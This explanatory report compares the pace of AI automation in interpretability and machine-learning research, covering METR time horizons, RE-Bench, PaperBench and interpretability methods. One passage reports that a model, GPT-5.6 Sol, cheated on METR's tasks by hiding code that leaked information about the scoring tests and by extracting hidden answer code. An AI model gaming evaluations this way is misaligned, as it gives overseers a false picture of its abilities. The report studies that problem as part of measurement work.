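# How fast interpretability research is being automated compared with machine-learning research

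## What is being compared and how two rates of automation can be compared

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so its developers often cannot tell how it reaches an answer. Interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the steps. Machine-learning research and engineering is the larger activity of making AI systems better, which includes designing and training models, speeding up the code they run on, and testing ideas for improvement. Language models now do part of both jobs. They describe single neurons and run experiments on other models for interpretability research, and they fix training code and reproduce published results for machine-learning research.

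In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether automation will speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, where they place interpretability, and they find little data on the question. No published study appears to measure on one scale how fast interpretability and machine-learning research are being automated, so any comparison has to rely on measurements that different people made for different purposes.

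### What interpretability researchers do

An interpretability investigation usually begins with a behaviour. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the sentence from its training text.

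The next step is to find which parts of the network are involved. The smallest part is a neuron, a unit that takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, its activation. Neurons are poor building blocks for an explanation because a typical neuron is active for several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

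Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns of activation across many neurons at once. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild the activations of the larger one from a big dictionary of directions while using only a few entries at a time. If x is the list of activations at some point in the network, the autoencoder approximates it as

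x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the present input, and nearly all the f are zero. A direction of this kind is an SAE feature, and it often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. The rebuilding loses information. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, putting a 16-million-entry dictionary into GPT-4 in place of the real activations left a model that predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. On the Dallas prompt they found groups of active features that they could label "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

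To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. The researcher then works out how the labelled parts act on one another. The result is a circuit, the subset of a model's components that together carry out a particular behaviour. The components can be features, but many studies use larger units: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process information at each position. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe a very small example, a two-layer network that reports the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. One MLP block marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer combines the marks into a fraction.

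A description is still a guess until someone intervenes on the network and sees whether the predicted thing happens. One standard intervention is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break down into three runs of the model. For the Dallas prompt it could go like this:

1. Run the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Run an altered prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".
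3. Run the original again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the Oakland run.

If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, that component carries information about the state. Copying altered values into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying original values into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

Steering is the other common intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations (x becomes x + αd) and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with an Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, as their circuit also predicted. They concluded that the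 model uses both two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut here.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that circuit analysis has typically needed several researchers and substantial time, because people must spot patterns in many experimental results and then design new prompts to test each hunch. The analysis also often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

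### How machine-learning engineering differs

Work on improving models usually aims to improve something measurable, such as a model's loss (its prediction error) or a program's speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, includes one such task that takes a skilled person about eight hours. The engineer must rewrite a tool for simulating financial trades to run on graphics chips, aiming to make it thirty times faster while keeping every function intact. A program can score the result without anyone reading the solution. Where a score is continuous, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold, such as a loss below some value, and count anything short of it as failure.

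No single number measures how good an explanation of a circuit is. Researchers can use numbers from patching and steering to refute a bad description, but these numbers are less useful for deciding whether "Texas" is the best label for a group of features, or whether the account has left out half the mechanism. Whether an explanation gives "satisfying insight" is a human judgment.

The contrast is one of degree, though. Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and they point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. The published evidence of automation in machine learning is therefore mostly about the work that is easiest to score, with much less about choosing what to try. Interpretability researchers also write a lot of ordinary code, so a better coding model helps them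 even if it cannot explain a circuit.

### Level, rate, tasks and fields

Two fields can be compared by their level of automation, which is how much of the work AI can do at a given date, or by their rate of automation, which is how fast that amount grows. The claim that AI does less of interpretability than of machine-learning engineering is about level, and it is easily confused with the claim that interpretability is automating more slowly. A field can be far behind another in level and still be automating at the same rate.

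METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares other kinds of work by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were at a much lower level, 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were doubling at about the same rate. METR put computer use roughly two years behind. This is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, which is between five and six doublings and takes a little under two years to close at four months per doubling. Self-driving was improving at a lower rate, only about 0.6 doublings a year. METR treats the computer-use estimate as quite uncertain because it had few benchmarks and lacked results for individual tasks.

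The other distinction is between automating a task and automating a field. Software already does much of the work of finding which components belong to a circuit, but Khan and colleagues observe that explaining what those components do remains largely manual. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation spends three weeks finding components and seven explaining them. A tool that finds them instantly has automated one task completely, but the investigation still takes seven weeks. METR similarly argues that the date when AI research as a whole is fully automated will likely depend on progress in the skills that are automated last.

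Machine-learning benchmarks can be misread in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a professional's working day. The human times come from people new to the project, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each task has a clear criterion of success that a program can check. Most jobs are messier. Chan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores can show that full automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. Doing research faster also does not necessarily mean learning things faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

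### Four ways to put the two on a common footing

The time a task takes a human is the unit that transfers best between the two fields, since an hour means the same thing in both. Researchers time specialists on many tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, as METR does for its published time horizons. Doing this for interpretability would require specialists willing to be timed, tasks that take from minutes to days, and a defensible pass mark for each task.

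It would also need longer tasks to be harder for AI, which is not guaranteed. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A benchmark of questions about videos did poorly by this measure because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Some interpretability tasks may be similar. Reading thousands of text snippets to label a feature is slow for a person, but the research organisation Epoch AI points out that AI systems quickly retrieve information from texts that most humans would need days to read. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by that rule a system that labels a million features has not shown a long horizon.

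An AI system's time horizon depends heavily on which humans supply the task times. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A system's horizon would differ by that factor depending on which group supplied the times. If horizons double every four months, the difference equals about 9 to 17 months of apparent progress. The choice of group changes the level of the horizon but not its growth rate, as long as the same sort of person supplies the times throughout.

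A second approach measures distance from an expert baseline, the result that human specialists obtain on the same task. It requires a starting score, an expert score and an AI score, which combine into a fraction:

(AI score − starting score) / (expert score − starting score)

The fraction is 0 at the start and 1 when the AI matches the experts, and its growth over successive models gives a rough rate. The experts must work under the same conditions as the AI, and their skill must be recorded. Chan and colleagues warn that human performance is hard to reproduce, which makes comparisons over several years unreliable.

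The difficulty is greater in interpretability, because an expert's published explanation often serves as the answer key. Haklay and colleagues checked one such explanation, that a certain attention head in the small model Pythia-160M attends to the previous token (a token is a word or word fragment). Across 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading against the published label would penalise an AI system for rejecting it, even though the system might be right, and would reward a system that had memorised the paper.

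A mismatch with the expert's circuit is weak evidence of an error, because there may not be one correct circuit to match. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure but carried out the same computation, and a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

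Testing the same models on both kinds of work separates differences between the fields from differences between the models. If one benchmark has results for last year's models and another for this year's, a gap between them could come from either. Chan and colleagues propose comparing improvements on safety-research tasks with improvements on capabilities-research tasks, but they add that evaluations for interpretability still need to be developed. The comparison needs several generations of models, since results from a single model can't show a rate of improvement. It also needs equal computing budgets and comparable harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act). A high correlation between the two sets of scores would not show that the rates are equal, because two scores can be perfectly correlated while one gains ten points and the other forty.

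Changing the tests partway through brings back the calendar problem. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks without remeasuring its pre-2023 models, and noted that it therefore could not directly compare growth rates on the old and new sets over the whole period.

The simplest comparison uses dates: when did AI first reach some milestone in each field? The milestone has to mean the same on both sides, for instance matching a typical specialist on a self-contained day's work, and somebody must have tested models soon after their release, or the date belongs to the test rather than to the ability. One milestone per field yields only a lag. A rate takes at least two. If machine learning passed a one-hour milestone in 2024 and a one-day milestone in 2025, and interpretability passed the same two in 2025 and 2027, the lag would have grown from one year to two, and interpretability would be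 the slower of the pair. (These dates are invented.)

### Why raw scores mislead

It is tempting to skip all this and compare how many percentage points each field's benchmarks gained in a year. A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Kwa and colleagues model an AI system's chance of success as an S-shaped function of task length, and METR gives about 0.6 as the average steepness on its own tasks. With time horizon h and task length t, both in hours:

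success = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When h equals t, the chance of success is one half, as the definition of the horizon requires. The formula also implies that the horizon for 80% success is about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, close to the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year, from 1 hour to 8 hours in the first year and from 8 to 64 hours in the second. Three tests measure this system and differ only in the task lengths their designers chose.

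| Length of the tasks | Success at h = 1 | Success at h = 8 | Success at h = 64 | Gain in year one | Gain in year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% | 97% | over 99% | 12 points | 2 points |
| 1 hour | 50% | 86% | 97% | 36 points | 12 points |
| 16 hours | 8% | 35% | 77% | 27 points | 41 points |

The underlying rate is identical in every row and in both years. Yet comparing the 7.5-minute test for interpretability with the one-hour test for machine learning would make machine learning appear to improve three times as fast in the first year. With the 16-hour test for machine learning, it would appear to improve about twenty times as fast in the second year. This happens because scores on the short test are already close to the maximum, while scores on the long test were still close to the minimum when the first year began. A flat score on easy tasks or a sudden jump on hard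 ones is therefore poor evidence that a field's progress has stalled or sped up.

Converting each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), partly solves the problem. This straightens the curve, so every row gains the same 1.8 per year, but it works only if the steepness is the same on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the true steepness on some interpretability test were 1.2. On one-hour tasks, a rise in the horizon from 1 to 8 hours would lift success from 50% to 97%. An analyst who assumed a steepness of 0.6 would interpret that as a rise to 64 hours, or six doublings instead of three. METR had this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems whose steepness is well above 0.6. Assuming the average steepness there made growth look faster than it was.

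Estimating the steepness requires results broken down by task or difficulty, along with the time humans take on each task, which interpretability studies rarely include. Some of their scores are also not success rates. For example, a machine-written description of a neuron is usually scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activity. That score doesn't correspond to a task length, so the formula cannot convert it into a horizon, and comparisons that use it have to rely on expert baselines, shared models or dates.

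## Research-engineering tasks timed against human experts

METR has timed skilled people on software and machine-learning tasks and given the same tasks to AI models dating back to GPT-2 in 2019. The resulting time horizons measure how far the automation of machine-learning research has advanced and how fast it is advancing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The first version of the test, which Kwa and colleagues published in 2025, had 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under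 an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a script that does it. The last seven are the eight-hour research-engineering problems of RE-Bench, a benchmark METR built to compare AI agents with machine-learning experts.

METR pays people with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks. Participants work in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens to deter cheating and pays bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other participants. Out of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286, after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They define a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had to estimate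 the length themselves.

These times could be too long or too short. Attempts that people gave up on don't count towards a task's length, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are more likely to be overestimates, because the participants are new to the project.

The AI agents got the same instructions and tools as the people. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. They fitted the S-shaped curve from the previous section to each model's results, which gives the model's horizon and the curve's steepness. Each task in a group of similar tasks counts for less in the fit. For example, if four tasks are variations on one crossword puzzle, each has half the normal weight.

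The method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, and in this suite they are. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explains about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Tasks of similar length still vary a lot in difficulty. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

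METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. Across all the models in the 2025 paper, the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 days at 50% success and every 213 days at 80%.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table below come from that release. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's website, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

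METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

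| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
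| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | none reported |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the values of recent models, so those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different set of tasks, and a 40-hour week would fall inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so these two values alone can't show how much better the newer model is.

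The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together, which shifts the whole line up without making it steeper. Even so, the doubling time depends on the starting year and on the tasks:

| Period and task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 212 days (171 to 249) | 3.3 times |
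| 2019 to late 2025, original suite | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 nearly halves the doubling time on the original suite, which suggests that progress has sped up. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. Switching to the new suite, with no change to the models, lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster.

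The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it covers a short period and few models, and METR gives no interval for it. About four months is a better estimate for recent years, since it is close to both the 131 days since 2023 and the 3.6 months in the November update. The seven-month figure covers a longer period, going back to GPT-2. Four months is also better for comparison with interpretability, because language models took over little of that work before 2023.

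*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to the January release, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Kwa and colleagues had projected from the older trend that horizons would reach one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A model with a horizon of one working week is about two doublings short of that.

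### Why the measurements became unreliable

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the others. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

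Three months after that model's release, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee explains that METR then had little evidence about where the model would start to fail, so the interval stretched to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

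Longer tasks extend the test's range, but timing them is expensive. If three people each spend a week on one task, METR pays for three weeks of skilled work for one data point, and more if some of them fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new tasks in the November update as estimates. The top of the scale therefore seems to depend more on researchers' estimates than the bottom does.

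Cheating adds a different kind of uncertainty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and reported three values for its horizon, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, though it believes that the prompts in the harness also affect how often models cheat. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.)

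An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 100 runs at 16-hour tasks, solving 30 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 43% if the cheating runs are left out. With the average steepness of 0.6 from the previous section, these rates correspond to horizons of about 6, 26 and 11 hours. The gap between the lowest and highest horizons is slightly more than two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate.

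No way of scoring a run in which the model cheated is clearly correct. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success rewards the model for finding the answers. The choice can also distort the estimated growth rate if newer models cheat more often than older ones. METR uses software and human reviewers to check runs for cheating, but the amount it finds depends on how well those checks work.

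### RE-Bench and the effect of a larger budget

A time horizon treats a task as either passed or failed. RE-Bench was designed to show how much progress people and AI agents make as they get more time. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, describe seven environments, each with a working but poor starting solution that the participant has to improve:

- speeding up a program that runs on graphics chips
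- speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model
- predicting the best settings for a large training run from small experiments
- repairing a language model whose word embeddings have been scrambled
- training a language model without using division or exponentials
- training GPT-2 to answer questions
- writing software that gets a language model to solve competitive-programming problems in Rust

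Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 1 for a strong reference solution, like the fraction in the previous section. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts, who scored above zero in 82% of them and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time budget, which could be split across several attempts with only the best one counting. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, and one agent wrote a program for graphics chips that ran faster than any expert's. But the agents gained much less from additional time than the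 experts did.

On these research-engineering tasks, AI did far better than experts with a two-hour budget, but experts did better with 32 hours, so a claim about the level of automation has to state the time budget. These scores also describe models from 2024, so they are a historical starting point and can't show how fast automation is progressing.

Kwa and colleagues later used RE-Bench to estimate METR's time horizons, counting an agent as successful only if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025, the best models usually fell short, so their partial progress counted as zero. A 12-hour horizon, like the one METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, implies a success rate of nearly 60% on a typical eight-hour task. This is a prediction from METR's curve relating success rate to task length, not an RE-Bench score.

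In 2026 METR introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* defines it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget, which includes the agent's running costs, computing power for experiments and human labour.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. METR used interviews with two of the most active contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. METR considers this number very uncertain.

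Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

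The result is mainly evidence of how capable the agents are, and like RE-Bench it suggests that people gain more from a larger budget than agents do. The newer models' better results suggest improvement, but two gains of this size on one problem are not enough to calculate a rate. The test was also hard because the agents started with a program that people had been improving for almost two years.

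### Neither suite is a test of interpretability

None of the seven RE-Bench environments is an interpretability task. The closest is repairing the scrambled language model, because the participant has to work out what is wrong inside a network. But the score depends only on how well the repaired model predicts text, so an agent can do well without explaining how the model works.

HCAST is harder to check because METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent AI developers from training on them. Kwa and colleagues don't list interpretability as a subject, and none of the example tasks they describe involves it. A few private tasks might be about interpretability, but they would have little influence on a horizon calculated from so many others. METR's time horizons are therefore evidence about machine-learning engineering and software, not interpretability.

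Kwa and colleagues report large improvements in reverse-engineering compiled programs, which means working out what a program does without seeing its original code. Circuit analysis is a similar task and uses some of the same skills. But people wrote the compiled program, so a scoring program can check answers against a known solution, while a trained network has no original code to compare an explanation against.

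### How much horizons differ between domains

METR's suites leave out interpretability, so the next best evidence is how much time horizons differ between the kinds of work METR has measured. Its 2025 study of several domains found that horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. The result from METR's own suite was therefore typical of this group.

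By comparison, time horizons for computer use would be much shorter, between half a minute and five minutes. Time horizons for self-driving grow slowly, doubling every 20 months.

AI performance on computer-use tasks is lower than in other domains but has improved about as quickly, which doesn't make the same pattern likely for interpretability. A program can check answers to mathematics contests, programming problems, science questions and most computer-use tasks, and AI developers can use these checks to both train and test models. Much of interpretability lacks such checks, so AI performance there may improve at a different rate. METR's sample includes too few domains, and too much checkable work, to settle this.

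### Clean tasks and messy research

Critics of METR's method argue that its tasks are too tidy to represent real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself published. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgment. Agents don't have to work with or compete against anyone, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the people who supplied the human times were a small and unrepresentative group, which would mainly affect the level of the time horizons.

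To test the objection that the tasks are too tidy, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that make work messy. A task scored a point for each factor, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored more than 8. Each extra point lowered AI models' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

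Messiness had no clear effect on the rate of improvement. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from 2023 to 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the tasks. Equal gains in percentage points don't always mean equal growth in horizon, for the reasons in the previous section, but Kwa and colleagues would have seen a plateau on messy tasks if there had been one, and they found none.

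This evidence doesn't cover real research. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is outside the range of their data. Extrapolating their 8-point penalty to those scores gives a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower. That range is too wide to be useful, and it depends on the penalty staying the same for tasks much messier than any in the suite. An interpretability investigation without a fixed question or an agreed measure of success would probably also score high on this scale.

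Data from inside AI companies also suggests that agents have shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. This implies a horizon of two to three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in METR's data, the horizon doubled about every four months, which matches METR's recent rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues instead that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted, and that the gap is widening. The two growth estimates cover different months and use different success rates, so OpenAI's data is stronger evidence of a much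 shorter horizon on real work than of any particular growth rate.

METR's November update included tasks that depend more directly on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is a lot like choosing an interpretability experiment, since both require deciding what is worth measuring and whether the result would mean anything. We can't tell from a score of zero how close the models came, so we can't estimate a rate of progress until some of their designs succeed.

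## Machine-learning competitions, paper replication and open-ended research

Each of METR's tasks has a goal and a test of whether the agent has reached it. In research, someone also has to choose the method and often decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that a program can score from research that needs human reviewers. The tests below range from rerunning existing code to answering an open research question.

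| Test | What the agent receives | What the agent has to supply | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | The code and data behind a published study | A working run that gives the published results | A program |
| PaperBench | The text of a paper | All the code and experiments | A language model with a detailed rubric |
| MLE-bench | A machine-learning competition | A method and the code for it | A program, against a human leaderboard |
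| PostTrainBench | A small language model and a benchmark to improve it on | Training data, a method and code | Mostly a program |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | Hypotheses, experiments and a finished paper | Researchers who have studied the same question |

### Rerunning and rebuilding published papers

In CORE-Bench, the agent reruns a study's code and confirms that it gets the same results. The test uses the published results as its reference, so it doesn't need a human competitor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. By "saturated", Anthropic means scores close to 100%, so the gain was a little over 60 percentage points a year. Interpretability code is probably no harder to rerun than other research code, so AI systems would be about as good at this kind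 of work in both fields.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning to replicate by writing the code themselves. The agents could browse the web but could not look at the papers' original code. The evaluators then ran each submission on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

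Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break the replication into small pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 in total. Each criterion checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. The replication score is the weighted share of criteria that the submission meets. Grading one submission by hand takes tens of hours, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge for about $66 per submission. Compared with human grades, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49.

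The best agent at the launch in April 2025 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. For an expert baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three attempts per paper and let only the most successful participant continue beyond the first week. On three papers, these attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The o1 agent was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour and the experts had overtaken it after 24 hours. METR found the same pattern on RE-Bench. (The experts could use AI assistants, so their score isn't a measure of unaided human work.)

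Even the experts fell far short of full replication. They met 72% of the criteria for writing code, but only 20% of those for running it and 9% of those for matching the papers' results. An AI system could therefore match the experts on PaperBench without reproducing most of what the papers found.

The launch results don't give a rate of improvement, because the models came out within about six months of each other and newer ones did not reliably do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, beat both o1, from December, and o3-mini, from January. Scores also depended heavily on the harness. When Starace and colleagues prevented the agents from stopping early and prompted them to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

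Later scores also need care because some researchers use PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant in which the judge only checks whether the code looks right. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of this variant and capped the running time of the standard agents at one hour. The o1 agent that scored 24.4% on the full benchmark scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. A reader who compared a Code-Dev result with a launch score from the full benchmark could therefore mistake this 19-point difference for progress.

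### The interpretability paper in PaperBench

One of the 20 papers is clearly about interpretability. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* is a case study of how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a language model's output less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper's rubric has 96 criteria, and 16 of them concern matching its results.

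Starace and colleagues published scores for every paper, which allows a small comparison. Each score in the table is an average, usually over three runs.

| Model | Could the agent stop early? | Interpretability paper | All 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 3.7% | 16.1% |
| o1 | Yes | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| o1 | No | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2.8% | 2.6% |
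| o3-mini | No | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 2.4% | 3.2% |

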